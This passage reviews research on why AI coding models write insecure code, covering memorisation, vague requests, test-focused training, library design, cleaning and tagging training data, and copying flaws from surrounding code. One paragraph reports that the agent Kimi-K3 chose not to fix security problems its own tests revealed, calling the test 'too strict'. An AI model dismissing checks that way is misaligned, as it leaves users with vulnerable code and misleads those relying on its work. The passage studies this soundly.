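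These tasks came from real software, so the flaws that the agents reproduced from memory were accidental. A model might reproduce a popular, deliberately insecure training application just as readily, because repetition in a corpus makes text easier to memorise, but Wu and colleagues did not test this. Memorisation also does not explain all the failures they examined, since other agents wrote original code and introduced new flaws.

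### Other reasons for the same flaws

A model that has never seen a bad example can still write insecure code if the request leaves out security. In the test by Wu and colleagues, the agents did best where the danger was memory errors, with 34% of attempts both working and secure. The check that prevents such an error is usually close to the code that needs it, and careful programmers include it routinely. The agents did worst where they had to decide which internet addresses a server may contact on a visitor's behalf (2.4%) and which information to withhold from a reply (0.7%). Those decisions depend on what the owner wants and where the program will run, which a model would not learn from a cleaner training corpus.

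Wu and colleagues then repeated the test with one extra sentence asking the agent to make the code secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of results that worked and were secure rose from 25% to 46% for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 16 to 17 points for two other agents, but by only one point for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The first three gains are far larger than the four points that Blain and Noiseux measured with older models and different tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol could evidently write many secure programs that it did not write by default.

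Models that write safer code when asked may still have learned their flaws from the training data. Programmers who write about security in a comment or a manual probably write safer code beside it than programmers who don't, so a model that had only learned to imitate public code would also improve when a request mentioned security. Even when Einstein and colleagues told their models which types of weakness to avoid, Semgrep found flaws in 23% of the programs.

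The flaws may also come from the training that follows pretraining, in which developers reward models for code that works. Wu and colleagues think that the current focus on passing tests may have taught agents to neglect security. They describe a task in which one agent, Kimi-K3, rebuilt a component that imports settings from uploaded files. It wrote 33 checks for its own code, and found and fixed a problem with damaged files in the process. None of the checks involved a malicious file, and all four hidden attacks succeeded. In other tasks, when Kimi-K3's own tests revealed a security problem, it decided not to fix it, reasoning that "the test is too strict".

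An agent rewarded only for working code might well behave like this. But most tests that human programmers publish also use harmless input, so an agent could have learned the habit from its training data. Wu and colleagues did not train agents with different rewards, which would have helped to separate these two explanations.

Some flaws became more common in newer models, which is hard to explain by public code alone because earlier models learned from it too. When Santos de Moura and colleagues asked for a function that searches a text, earlier models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that looked for the exact characters the user typed. The newest ones wrote code that treated the input as a regular expression, a search pattern with special symbols, which lets an attacker enter a pattern that keeps the computer busy for a very long time. Perhaps later training favours more general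 and impressive solutions, but Santos de Moura and colleagues leave the cause open.

Models may also have learned about a risk but fail to account for it while writing code. Yan and colleagues had each model list a task's possible vulnerabilities before writing any code, then checked the code with CodeQL. Listing them first reduced the targeted flaws by only 1.9% on average, though the reduction for GPT-4o was 12.4%. These hints were most useful when they named the weakness, explained how it could arise in that task and described how to avoid it, but smaller models often failed to produce such hints. Models seem to recognise flaws in finished code more easily than they foresee them. More training on secure examples might help, but so might better reasoning.

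The design of programming libraries has a surprisingly large effect on how often models write insecure code. In one task used by Santos de Moura and colleagues, models wrote code to check the digital signature on a login token. In Go, 73% of the working programs were insecure because they accepted signatures made with more algorithms than they should have. The figure was 4% in Python, where the library requires the programmer to specify an algorithm to read a token, and almost every program did. Training data could also explain part of the difference. The library has imposed the same rule on human programmers, so the public Python code from which the models learned must contain few examples of this mistake.

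More than one of these causes can contribute to the same flaw, so counting insecure programs won't separate them. Researchers can separate them by running controlled training comparisons or by tracing a distinctive flaw from a public source into a model's output.

### A file server copied for fifteen years

Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, came close to following a flaw in this way. The flaw, a path traversal (CWE-22), occurs in a short program for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers. The program serves files from one folder to a website's visitors but doesn't check that the requested file is inside that folder, so an attacker can read other files on the same computer.

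The oldest copy that Akhoundali and colleagues found dates from 2010. It is in a GitHub gist, a page for sharing short pieces of code. The gist became unusually popular, with 543 stars and 204 forks. In 2012 a developer commented that the code was vulnerable. Another raised the same concern in 2014, but someone else tested the code and declared it safe. The argument resumed in 2018, and a defender of the code insisted that the latest critic had misunderstood the issue.

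Both sides probably argued in good faith. Web browsers and curl, a common tool for sending web requests, normally tidy up an address before sending it, which happens to remove the attack. A developer who tried the attack with either would see it fail, but an attacker can use a tool that sends the address unchanged.

Meanwhile the code spread to documentation written by Mozilla's developer community, which published it in 2015 and did not correct it until 2022. Later in 2015 it appeared on the programming forum Stack Overflow, where the flaw survived several edits, and in 2016 it appeared under another question there. A reader suspected a vulnerability but couldn't confirm it, so people kept assuming the code was safe. One of the two Stack Overflow pages has had more than 758,000 views. Several Node.js courses taught the same code.

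To find out how many projects had adopted the vulnerable code, Akhoundali and colleagues searched GitHub for files that contained its typical terms. They ran Semgrep on 41,833 files, and it flagged 8,397. They started 4,489 of the flagged programs automatically and attacked each one by trying to read a test file they had placed outside the permitted folder. The attack worked in 1,756 cases, which confirmed that these were not false alarms from the static analysis. The true total must be higher, because GitHub limits the number of search results and many programs would not start automatically. They started the 30 most popular of those programs by hand, and 9 were vulnerable. They sent full reports to 464 projects, of which 63 fixed the flaw.

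They then asked eight chatbots, counting the modes of Microsoft's Copilot separately, to write a file server without outside libraries. They sent each chatbot every request ten times and attacked the resulting programs.

| Request | Vulnerable programs |
|---|---|
| A file server, with no mention of security | 76 of 80 |
| The same conversation, after a request to make the server secure | 42 of 80 |
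| A secure file server from the start | 56 of 80 |

GPT-3.5 and one of the Copilot modes never produced a secure version, whatever the request.

Akhoundali and colleagues conclude that the chatbots have learned the vulnerable pattern. This is plausible, given how popular the pages were and how many projects had copied them. But they did not inspect any training data, and they recorded whether an attack worked without measuring how closely the code resembled the gist. The chatbots could also have made the same mistake as the original programmer independently. The simplest program that serves files from a folder has this flaw, and it passes every ordinary test. Asking for a server without outside libraries made the mistake more likely, since it ruled out libraries that might have included the missing check.

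A model that merely predicted its corpus would write the flawed version about as often as the flaw appears among all published file servers of this kind. That rate would be useful to know, but the GitHub search can't provide it. Many of the files that Semgrep passed as safe contained the search terms but were not such servers.

Even if the chatbots did learn the flaw from public code, Akhoundali and colleagues can't tell whether the tutorials or the projects that copied them had more influence. This matters for cleaning a corpus because a gist, two Stack Overflow pages and a few courses are fairly easy to remove, but the copies are scattered over at least 1,756 projects under different names. Most of the project owners have not fixed them.

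The sources were also tutorials with mistakes in them rather than intentionally insecure code, and when someone did add a warning, others contradicted it. The chatbots' behaviour therefore suggests how a popular mistake might affect a model when it appears in training data as good advice, but it is weak evidence about the effect of examples that are labelled as insecure.

The chatbots in the experiment are now several generations old, but later tests of path traversal in general, though not of this file server, suggest that the problem persists. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that the newest models from OpenAI and DeepSeek had improved a great deal, but at least half of the working code from every other company's newest models was still vulnerable. When the task was to unpack an archive, programs in C and C++ followed an example in the request that lacked the necessary check, while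 programs in Go mostly included the check. In Wu and colleagues' test, about 74% of the working programs in the path-traversal tasks were vulnerable.

Another of their tasks is a closer match. It came from LocalAI, a Go program for running AI models on one's own server, and included a function that reads a file from a location supplied by the user. All six agents left out the check that the file is inside the permitted folder, which the Node.js program from 2010 also lacks. They may have memorized LocalAI's own vulnerable code, which was public, or written the shortest function that fitted the description. They are unlikely to have learned this omission from a JavaScript tutorial.

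## Experiments that remove or add insecure training code

Controlled training comparisons could show whether the chatbots copied the file server's flaw from public code or made the same mistake independently. The published experiments on security change only the fine-tuning data, mostly in small models, and leave the pretraining corpus as it was. They therefore do not test the common assumption, made for example in *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, that the root of model insecurity is pretraining data. In the largest experiment, a model wrote fewer flaws after fine-tuning on code from which researchers had removed such flaws. None of the experiments separates intentionally insecure code from ordinary insecure code, so it is unknown how much of this effect comes from the intentional kind.

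### Cleaning 4.4 million Python functions

In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) took about 24 million Python files from The Stack and extracted every function that had a docstring, a description written at the top of the function. The description became the request, and the function became the answer that the model should learn to give. They removed clutter such as parameter lists from the descriptions and discarded any with fewer than ten words. They also deleted the comments inside the code, gave every function the same layout, and left out very long functions and those with "test" in their names. This produced 5.5 million pairs, of which they used 4,413,130 for training and 551,641 for the final test.

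They then ran Semgrep on the training functions with 686 rules, 582 of which concern security. It flagged 219,723 functions (4.98%), and another 37,253 were not valid Python. More than half of the issues were departures from good practice, such as opening a file without specifying its text encoding. About a fifth of the flagged functions, or roughly 1% of the training set, had security issues. The most common was unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502), in which a program rebuilds objects from data that an attacker may have altered. SQL injection was also among the top five.

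The share of "low-quality" code in a corpus depends heavily on the tool used to measure it. Siddiq and colleagues earlier reported problems in 39–97% of the functions in three other datasets, but their analyser counted bad indentation and long lines as problems.

Improta and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, a small open model, one on all 4.4 million functions and the other on the 4,156,154 left after removing the flagged and invalid ones. Each model then wrote all 551,641 test functions, and Semgrep checked the results with the same rules. For comparison, they also tested the model as released. To see whether the cleaning had made the model worse at programming, they used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with automatic tests.

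| | No further training | Full training set | Cleaned training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions that Semgrep flagged | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions that were not valid Python | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| HumanEval problems solved | 39% | 51% | 50% |

Cleaning the training set reduced the share of flagged functions by almost two thirds. The difference of one percentage point on HumanEval could easily be due to chance.

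### The effect on security flaws alone

These results cover every kind of issue that Semgrep reports, and most of them have nothing to do with attackers. Improta and colleagues give each model's total number of issues and the percentage of each type, but no separate result for security. The counts by type in the next table are calculated from those two figures, not reported in their paper.

| Type of issue | No further training | Full training set | Cleaned training set | Change from full to cleaned |
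|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 27,800 | 47,900 | 13,800 | −71% |
| Good practice | 28,600 | 18,400 | 4,600 | −75% |
| Security | 5,150 | 5,030 | 2,760 | −45% |
| Correctness | 1,120 | 1,880 | 1,280 | −32% |
| All issues | 62,715 | 73,251 | 22,466 | −69% |

Security issues fell by 45%, compared with 69% for all issues. Two thirds of the overall reduction came from maintainability issues. The model trained on the full set tended to leave out the parentheses needed to call a method in Python, and to write `if` statements that do the same thing whether or not the condition is true. Programmers rarely make either mistake, so a flaw can be far more common in a model's output than in its training data.

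About 1 in 100 training functions had a security issue, and the model trained on them produced about 0.9 security issues per 100 functions. The model trained on the cleaned set, which contained no functions that Semgrep had flagged, still produced 0.5. More than half of the security issues therefore did not depend on flagged examples in the fine-tuning data. The model may have learned them in pretraining or produced them without copying anything.

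The released model's output had about 5,150 security issues before Improta and colleagues trained it, almost the same number as after training on the full set. The comparison is rough because more of the released model's functions were invalid. Still, training on the full set does not seem to have added many security flaws, whereas training on the cleaned set removed a good number. The experiment is therefore better evidence that clean examples can suppress existing flaws than that insecure examples create new ones.

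### Other explanations for the improvement

Semgrep both selected the functions to remove and graded the output. Flaws that matched none of its rules stayed in both training sets and were not counted in the results. If the cleaned data led the model to write the same flaw in a form that Semgrep does not recognise, the count would fall without any gain in security. Improta and colleagues checked 400 reported issues by hand and judged 97.75% correct, so false alarms are not a serious problem, but this check could not reveal missed flaws. Grading the output with a different analyser, or attacking the generated programs, would have been a stronger test.

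Even a correct Semgrep report may not describe a vulnerability. In one example, the models were asked to write a function that hashes the ID of a vehicle listing, or turns it into a short fingerprint. The model trained on the full set used MD5, an old method that is no longer safe for digital signatures, and Semgrep flagged it. The other model used SHA-256, which is stronger. Most security engineers would welcome the change, but MD5 may do no harm if the website uses the fingerprint only to tell listings apart.

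Duplicate code may have exaggerated the effect of cleaning. Improta and colleagues do not describe removing duplicate functions, so the test set probably contains copies of some training functions. Both fine-tuned models wrote about 11% of the test functions exactly as the original programmer had, compared with 3% for the released model. When a test function is a copy of a flawed training function, the model fine-tuned on the uncleaned data can reproduce the memorized code, but the model fine-tuned on the cleaned data was not trained on that function during fine-tuning. Cleaning might make less difference for requests that resemble nothing in the training set.

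Each result also comes from a single training run, and testing many functions doesn't show how much results vary between runs. The gap in flagged functions is probably too large to come from that variation alone. The gap in security issues is smaller, and repeated runs would show how stable it is.

The experiment also can't show which removals mattered. The cleaned set excluded every function that Semgrep flagged, whether for an SQL injection or for opening a file carelessly. Programmers who are careless about one may also be careless about the other, in ways that Semgrep does not detect. To isolate the effect of security issues, researchers would have to remove only the 1% of functions that have them.

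The largest gap in the experiment is pretraining. DeepSeek-Coder had already been trained on 2 trillion tokens, mostly code, before it was fine-tuned on either version of the data. Improta and colleagues did not have access to that corpus and say they can't trace the released model's flaws to it. Their experiment therefore supports the recommendation to fine-tune on clean code, but it doesn't show how many flaws a model would write if its whole corpus had been clean.

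The functions that Semgrep removed probably included intentionally insecure code, but most signs of intent had already been lost when the data was prepared. Improta and colleagues separated each function from its project and deleted its comments, including any that said the code was vulnerable on purpose. Only a warning in the description could have survived. The experiment therefore treated a labelled lesson in SQL injection the same as carelessly written code from a shop's website, and it can't show whether a model would have learned less from the lesson if the label had remained.

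### One usable answer in five

In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) ran a similar but much smaller experiment, using Bandit as the filter. They took 113,811 Python functions from CodeSearchNet, an older collection of code from GitHub, and removed the 6,965 that Bandit flagged, about 6% rather than the 10–15% they had expected. They then fine-tuned two copies of CodeT5, a small pretrained model, one on the full set and one on the remaining functions. They gave each model five requests for which a careless answer would be insecure, such as encrypting a string or running a command on the computer.

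Neither model programmed well enough for much of a comparison. When asked to run a command, the model trained on the full set repeated the same two lines dozens of times and never ran anything. Neither model wrote any encryption code, and when asked to evaluate an expression, both wrote code that did not work. Both loaded data from a file safely.

Only the request to look up a user in an SQL database produced a difference. The model trained on the full set pasted the username directly into the query, and Bandit flagged it. The model trained on the cleaned set used parameters, but it repeated the conditions many times and its code needed repairs before it could run. Xia and Alalfi sent every request three times but received identical answers, so the repetitions added no information.

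Xia and Alalfi write in their abstract that the cleaned data led to "fewer security issues". This is literally true, since Bandit found one issue in the first model's output and none in the second's. In the body of the paper, they more accurately call the result "weak but supporting evidence". Two models trained on slightly different data could easily differ in one answer by chance. The experiment agrees in direction with the result of Improta and colleagues but adds almost no support for it.

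### Repairing flawed files instead of removing them

Repairing insecure code might work better than removing it, if removal leaves gaps in what a model learns. For *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) started with 150,000 Python files from GitHub and dropped 9,332 that were too short, too long or impossible to parse. The analysers Bandit, Semgrep and Snyk reported 42,753 vulnerabilities in 26,147 of the remaining files. Automatic tools fixed about 8,200 of these files, and three security experts reviewed and repaired the other 17,907 by hand.

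The resulting training set has 140,668 files, the same number that remained after the size check, so Lee and colleagues seem to have repaired and kept nearly every flawed file. This is a manual counterpart to the version-history replacement that Jahanshahi and Mockus propose. The experts finished in three weeks, averaging about 400 files per person per working day, so they can't have studied most files for long.

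Lee and colleagues used this set to fine-tune eight open models with seven methods that train only a small number of additional values and leave the model itself unchanged. In prompt-tuning, which worked best, these values act like a few invisible tokens in front of every request. The researchers tested the models on 81 requests that tend to produce vulnerabilities, at six temperature settings, which control how often a model chooses less likely tokens. This gave 486 programs for each combination of model and method.

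The best result came from CodeGen2 16B, a model with 16 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, 67.3% of its programs compiled and contained no flaw that the analysers detected. After prompt-tuning, 80.9% did. This measure is the product of two others, the share of programs that compile and the share of those that are secure:

before: 0.868 × 0.775 = 0.673

after: 0.955 × 0.847 = 0.809

If the fine-tuning had only made more programs compile, the result would have been 0.955 × 0.775 = 0.740, so about half of the gain comes from code that compiles more often. The relevant change for the insecure-suggestion rate is the drop in programs that compiled but contained a flaw, from 95 to 71 of the 486 (19.5% to 14.6%).

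Even this smaller improvement may not be due to the repairs. Lee and colleagues did not fine-tune any model on the unrepaired versions of the same files, so they can't separate the effect of secure code from the effect of further practice with tidy Python. Changing the temperature alone made a larger difference, raising the share of secure programs from CodeGen2 16B before any fine-tuning from 36% at the lowest setting to 80% at the highest. The exact size of the gain is also uncertain, because the results at the six temperatures average 62% before prompt-tuning and 71% after it, when these averages should equal the overall figures of 67% and 81%.

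Prompt-tuning and a related method reduced SQL injection and command injection by about 92%, but path traversal and hardcoded passwords hardly changed. This may be because a safe database query looks much the same in every program, so a model can learn it from examples, while the folder a visitor may read and the place where a password should be stored differ between programs. If so, cleaner training data would help most with flaws that have a standard fix.

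Lee and colleagues removed 12,847 flawed examples from a set of 200,000 Java examples and fine-tuned CodeLlama 7B, another open model, on the rest. With prompt-tuning, the share of programs that compiled without a detected flaw rose from 52% to 57%. This study also lacked a comparison with a model fine-tuned on all the examples.

### Unreviewed and checked programs

In *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?*, Mou, Deng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small general chatbot from Meta, separately on unreviewed code and on checked code. The unreviewed code came from CodeAlpaca, a popular set of about 20,000 programming exercises. They inspected 2,000 of these by hand and found vulnerabilities in 4.4%. For the checked code, they generated new programs and kept only those classified as free of vulnerabilities by a second model, which they had trained to judge security.

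The researchers used two tests. Their own has 324 unfinished programs for a model to complete. CyberSecEval, which comes from outside their project, covers more types of flaw. In the table, the percentages for their own test combine the results of its two parts.

| Fine-tuning data | Secure programs, their own test | Score on CyberSecEval | HumanEval problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 23.4% | 14.5% |
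| Unreviewed exercises | 48% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| Checked programs | 74% | 26.3% | 16.0% |
| Both | 71% | 29.7% | 18.8% |

On Mou and colleagues' own test, the unreviewed exercises made the model less secure and the checked programs made it much more secure. On CyberSecEval, both kinds of data raised the security score, and the unreviewed exercises raised it more. Mou and colleagues conclude that unreviewed code may compromise security, but only their own test supports this.

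Their own test also favours the checked programs. They created those programs with the same procedure that produced most of the test's scenarios, and the model that approved the programs for training also graded the test answers. This weakness is similar to that of using Semgrep twice. The gap between 48% and 74% may therefore partly reflect how well the model learned that style of problem.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of vulnerabilities, because the two datasets contain different tasks. The reviewers noticed no vulnerability in more than 95% of the exercises they inspected. A model trained on short exercises, where programmers wouldn't normally check for hostile input, might learn to omit such checks even if none of the exercises were vulnerable. Mou and colleagues could have tested this by removing the vulnerable exercises from CodeAlpaca and fine-tuning on the rest.

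Injection, memory errors and exposure of private data are the most common broad categories of flaws in both the exercises and the model's output. This is weak evidence of copying, since these flaws are common in most collections of code, whether written by people or models.

*SecPI* (2026) gives another reason not to attribute every change in security to vulnerable examples, since the kind of problem in a fine-tuning set can evidently affect security even when nobody has added or removed a vulnerability. SecPI is a method of fine-tuning models that reason in writing before they answer, so that they consider security without a reminder. Security improved even when none of the training tasks were critical to security. Those tasks were realistic, and the written reasoning still analysed possible dangers. Training on self-contained puzzles from programming contests made the code less secure and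 less likely to work.

### How the amount of insecure data matters

Experiments that remove flawed examples compare only two amounts, all of them or none. In an early experiment that varied the share, *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* (Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues, 2024) found that vulnerable output rose steadily in two pretrained models as the vulnerable share of the training set rose from about 0.7% to 5.8%. The increase was less regular in a model without pretraining.

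This is what one would expect from next-token prediction. However, the percentages don't carry over to a real corpus, because the whole training set had fewer than 700 examples, so a few dozen could be most of what a model saw about a particular task. The researchers also measured the output only on requests that could lead to the type of flaw they were studying.

*Poison with Style* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on vulnerable code from public sources did not significantly increase vulnerable output for some types of weakness. There is no general rule yet for how many insecure suggestions a given amount of insecure code will cause, and the number probably varies by flaw and model.

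### The missing test of intentionally insecure code

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Generation and Training*, reviewed 114 papers on the quality of training data and generated code. Ten of the papers link vulnerable training examples to insecure output, but He and colleagues describe none of the ten as testing teaching or challenge code. The link is less direct in some of them. Jahanshahi and Mockus counted outdated files in The Stack but did not train a model, and others measured only the output of finished models. He and colleagues say that provenance and controlled attribution, which means tracing an output to its cause in the training data, still need research.

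Their review does include one controlled experiment on pretraining. Researchers trained an existing model on a further 50 billion tokens, removing programs that would not compile and keeping the model, the amount of text and the other data the same. The resulting model wrote more correct code. Such a comparison is therefore feasible, at least in continued pretraining, but the researchers measured only whether programs worked. Nobody appears to have published a pretraining experiment that removes insecure code and then measures security.

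Attribution studies instead start with an insecure suggestion and look for the training examples that led to it. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) does this for fine-tuning data, but tests the method on examples that the researchers had planted. No published study appears to have traced an insecure suggestion to a vulnerable-by-design application or a CTF challenge.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes the closest thing to a direct test. An AI agent examined a model fine-tuned on 6,000 insecure answers, all to users who said they wanted vulnerable code for teaching or research. The agent concluded that the model now wrote vulnerable code in response to ordinary requests as well. This was the agent's judgement, not a measured rate of insecure suggestions. The examples were also answers in a conversation, not files from a teaching repository, and they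 made up the entire fine-tuning set. The set included no ordinary requests with secure answers, so it gave the model no examples of when insecure code was unwanted.

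## Whether labels and surrounding text keep a bad example apart

Intentionally insecure examples may do little harm if a model learns to reproduce their flaws only after a label such as "vulnerable on purpose". But many files never had a label or lost it when they were added to a corpus, so the harm depends on how many of these examples the model can tell apart from ordinary code.

### An invented example

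In a hypothetical corpus, ordinary code calls a certain function 1,000 times, 950 safely and 50 unsafely. A model that matches this corpus writes the unsafe version 5% of the time. Teaching projects then add 100 deliberately unsafe calls. If the model can't distinguish u of these from ordinary code, the unsafe share in ordinary contexts becomes (50 + u) / (1,000 + u).

| Deliberate examples that the model can't tell apart | Unsafe uses among all uses | Unsafe share |
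|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 1,000 | 5.0% |
| 10 of 100 | 60 of 1,010 | 5.9% |
| All 100 | 150 of 1,100 | 13.6% |

Setting 90 of the 100 examples apart prevents almost nine tenths of the increase. But even with perfect labels the share is still 5%, because programmers wrote the other 50 unsafe uses without knowing they were unsafe.

Labels matter more where teaching code is common. Suppose ordinary login pages use the call 100 times, 5 of them unsafely, and all 100 deliberate examples are login pages too. The unsafe share of calls on login pages rises from 5% to 52.5% if the model can't distinguish any of the deliberate examples from ordinary code, and to 13.6% if it can distinguish 90 of them.

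A model may recognise an unlabelled CTF challenge by its style, or fail to use a label that is there, so the number of insecure examples it sets apart can differ from the number that are labelled. Nobody appears to have measured how many a real model sets apart.

### Labels that drop out of the training text

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes the dataset collected for Codex, which contained only Python files from 54 million GitHub repositories. The dataset included no READMEs, so only a comment or other text inside a Python file could have marked its code as deliberately insecure.

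A comment at the top of a file can also be lost, because a training window that starts in the middle of the file leaves the comment out. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) reports that models improved when every window started with a new document, and improved further when they couldn't use one document to predict the next. In a code corpus that treats every file as a document, this second change would stop a model from using a README to predict the code it describes, even if the two were side by side.

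### Flawed code in the prompt

Researchers can test how context affects a model without training it, by putting flawed or sound code in the prompt, the text that the model continues. Chen and colleagues did this with Codex in 2021 and found that it wrote worse code after examples with subtle bugs, such as a loop that runs one time too many, than after good examples. The gap was wider in larger models, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little.

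Chen and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which rewards a model for continuing a file in the way it began, even when the model could write better code. They predicted that Codex would also continue insecure code with insecure code, but the experiment tested only ordinary bugs. The result partly supports the argument for labels, since a label can work only if the model adapts to its context. It also means that a programmer whose file contains a mistake may get more mistakes from the model without asking for them.

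Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, took 200 C and C++ functions with real vulnerabilities, covering 75 CWE types, and the patched version of each. They showed either the vulnerable or the patched version to six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked for a new function that solved a different problem in the same programming style. A language model then judged whether the new function had the same type of weakness as the vulnerable original.

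On average, the judge found the weakness in 48.7% of the functions written after a vulnerable example and 45.4% of those written after a patched one. The difference ranged from 1.0 to 5.5 percentage points across models and was never statistically significant. Wu, Li and colleagues conclude that models don't learn vulnerabilities from examples in their context.

This conclusion is too strong for the data. With 200 functions in each group, each model's difference is uncertain by about ten points either way, and all six differences are in the same direction. The paper's counts also don't match its percentages, and they suggest a larger effect. Across the six models, 287 functions had the flaw only after the vulnerable example and about 187 only after the patched one, which would be a gap of eight points.

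The judge is another weak point. In a separate test, Wu, Li and colleagues found that language models were mediocre at telling vulnerable functions from sound ones, scoring 0.61 to 0.66 out of 1. A judge that makes many errors can hide a real difference. The request may also have hidden a difference, because the original flaw often can't occur in a new function for a different problem.

### Flawed code elsewhere in the project

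Two studies from November 2026 set tasks in which the same flaw could occur again, and both found an effect. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) took 145 tasks from real vulnerabilities in 51 projects. The researchers removed the vulnerable passage, had models rewrite it with other code from the project as context, and attacked the result. In 74 of the tasks, the project contained another piece of code with the same weakness. When the researchers added one such piece to a context that already included the right safety check, the share of programs that worked but were open to attack rose by 6.3 percentage points. Irrelevant code of the same length raised it by 0.6 points.

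In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested coding agents, which choose which files to read. In one experiment, three agents wrote web applications in a folder that also held up to five finished ones. The new applications didn't depend on the finished ones, and the prompt didn't mention them. On average, the share of new applications that worked and withstood every attack was 3.4 percentage points lower when the finished applications were insecure than when there were none, and 4.4 points higher when they were secure.

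In a second experiment, five agents filled in missing code in real C and C++ projects. Sun and colleagues prepared two versions of each project: a secure one, where similar code elsewhere had the necessary safety check, and an insecure one, where it lacked the check. GPT-5.6 Sol's code built and resisted the attack in 91% of attempts in the secure version and 42% in the insecure one. The average gap for the five agents was 35.4 percentage points.

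The second gap is much larger, probably because the agents had to read the surrounding code to do the task. It also combines the harm from bad examples with the help from good ones, since the experiment had no neutral version of each project. It comes from only 20 tasks, which the researchers chose because similar code existed elsewhere in the project.

Sun and colleagues also gave the agents insecure neighbouring code whose flaws could not occur in the new application. This barely changed the security of the new code, which may explain why Wu, Li and colleagues found such a small difference. The result also suggests that agents copy particular solutions, rather than writing less secure code in general when they see a flaw.

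The insecure web applications in this study resemble a security-training application without its README, because the researchers removed the security fixes on purpose and nothing in the folder disclosed this. The agents could often have recognised the problem, since they found the flaw in 69.9% of their own vulnerable programs when Sun and colleagues later asked for a review. When asked to explain the code instead, they said in 76.5% of cases that the vulnerable choice came from similar code elsewhere. Agents may therefore copy flaws that they are able to recognise.

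Sun and colleagues added a warning to the prompt that told agents to be careful with existing code and not to bring in bugs from it. In the web tasks, the warning cancelled the harm from insecure neighbouring code for Claude Opus 5, reduced it for GLM 5.3 and made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the C and C++ tasks, it narrowed the gap but did not close it. The warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code compared with an instruction to follow the existing style, so it seems to have made agents rely less on existing code of any kind. The study did not include a comment beside the flawed passage, which would be a more specific warning.

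Names and distance also affect whether models write secure code. When Yu and colleagues gave a safety check a neutral name throughout a project, the share of secure programs fell by 3.1 points, so models apparently recognise some checks by names such as `check_permission`. Moving the check to the middle of the context lowered the share by 0.6 points when the context was 4,000 tokens long and by 5.9 points when it was 64,000. If warnings behave in the same way, a notice far from the code will have less effect than a comment next to it, and longer training windows will only partly solve the problem of distant READMEs. The median project in the study has 1.1 million tokens, and only 6% of the projects would fit into a window of 128,000.

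### Why prompt experiments don't settle the effect of training

An insecure example in a prompt affects one conversation, while training on the example changes the model and may affect the code it writes for people whose files contain no such example. Either effect can occur without the other. A model trained only on secure code might still copy a flawed function from its prompt, because programs usually continue in the style in which they began. A model that ignored every flawed example in its prompts might still write a flaw it learned in pretraining.

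A prompt contains a few examples right next to the request, whereas a training corpus may contain hundreds of copies of a flaw among billions of other files. The prompt experiments therefore support one premise of the argument for labels, that models adjust their output to the surrounding code, but they can't show how many deliberate examples a model sets apart during training. To measure that, researchers would have to train one model on labeled insecure files and another on the same files without labels, then send both the same ordinary requests. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for teaching or challenge code.

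### Control tags

The closest research is on control tags. Developers attach these markers to training text to indicate a property, such as quality, and can then set them when they use the model. In 2021, Chen and colleagues suggested labeling code in the pretraining data by quality, then asking the model for high-quality code.

Several groups have since tried tags, mostly on other properties. Korbak, Shi and colleagues marked text as good or bad in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). Gao and colleagues marked each web page with its source, a form of metadata conditioning (training on text together with information about it). In *CodeBC* (2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues used tags for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain.

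| | Tag in training | Tag at use | Measured | Security tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | "Good" or "bad" before each sentence or line, in pretraining | "Good" | Offensive text, personal information, Python style | No |
| Gao and colleagues | Web domain before each page, in the first 90% of pretraining | None, or a suitable domain | Knowledge and reasoning, offensive text | No |
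| Wang and colleagues | "Security" or "vulnerable" with each request, in fine-tuning | "Security" | Similarity to reference code, compilation, vulnerabilities | Yes |

Korbak and colleagues trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch. They scored each sentence or line with an automatic tool, then put a "good" marker before those that reached a threshold and a "bad" marker before nearly all the rest. Bad text stayed in the corpus, so a model could still learn grammar and facts from it. They measured toxicity with a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is offensive. The average score was 0.0011 for text generated with the "good" marker, compared with 0.0141 for an ordinary model trained on the same text.

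Tags worked better when they were present from the start. When Korbak and colleagues introduced tags only for the last half or the last tenth of the training data, none of the resulting models matched those trained with tags throughout. But the tags did not erase what the models had learned from bad text. Over ten rounds of prompts written to provoke offensive answers, the tagged model's offensiveness score kept rising, though it stayed far below the ordinary model's.

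The results for code were less favourable to tags. Korbak and colleagues tagged Python lines by whether they followed PEP 8, a style guide that covers spacing, line length and the like. Discarding the worst files and training repeatedly on the rest produced better style than tagging did, and at least equal scores on the HumanEval programming problems. Tags had no clear advantage over removal in the only pretraining experiment here that involved code.

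Security flaws would also be harder to tag than bad style. A style checker can find nearly every violation of a fixed set of rules, but when Yu and colleagues ran static analysers on programs they had successfully attacked, the analysers missed 40%. In the invented example, 150 of the 1,100 uses are unsafe once the teaching code is included. An analyser that missed 40% of these and raised no false alarms would leave 60 unsafe uses among the 1,010 tagged "good", or 5.9%. The share is the same when the model sets 90 deliberate examples apart, but a tag for the flaw itself also catches accidental mistakes. A perfect flaw tag would therefore bring the share to zero, whereas a perfect label for the author's intent would leave it at 5%.

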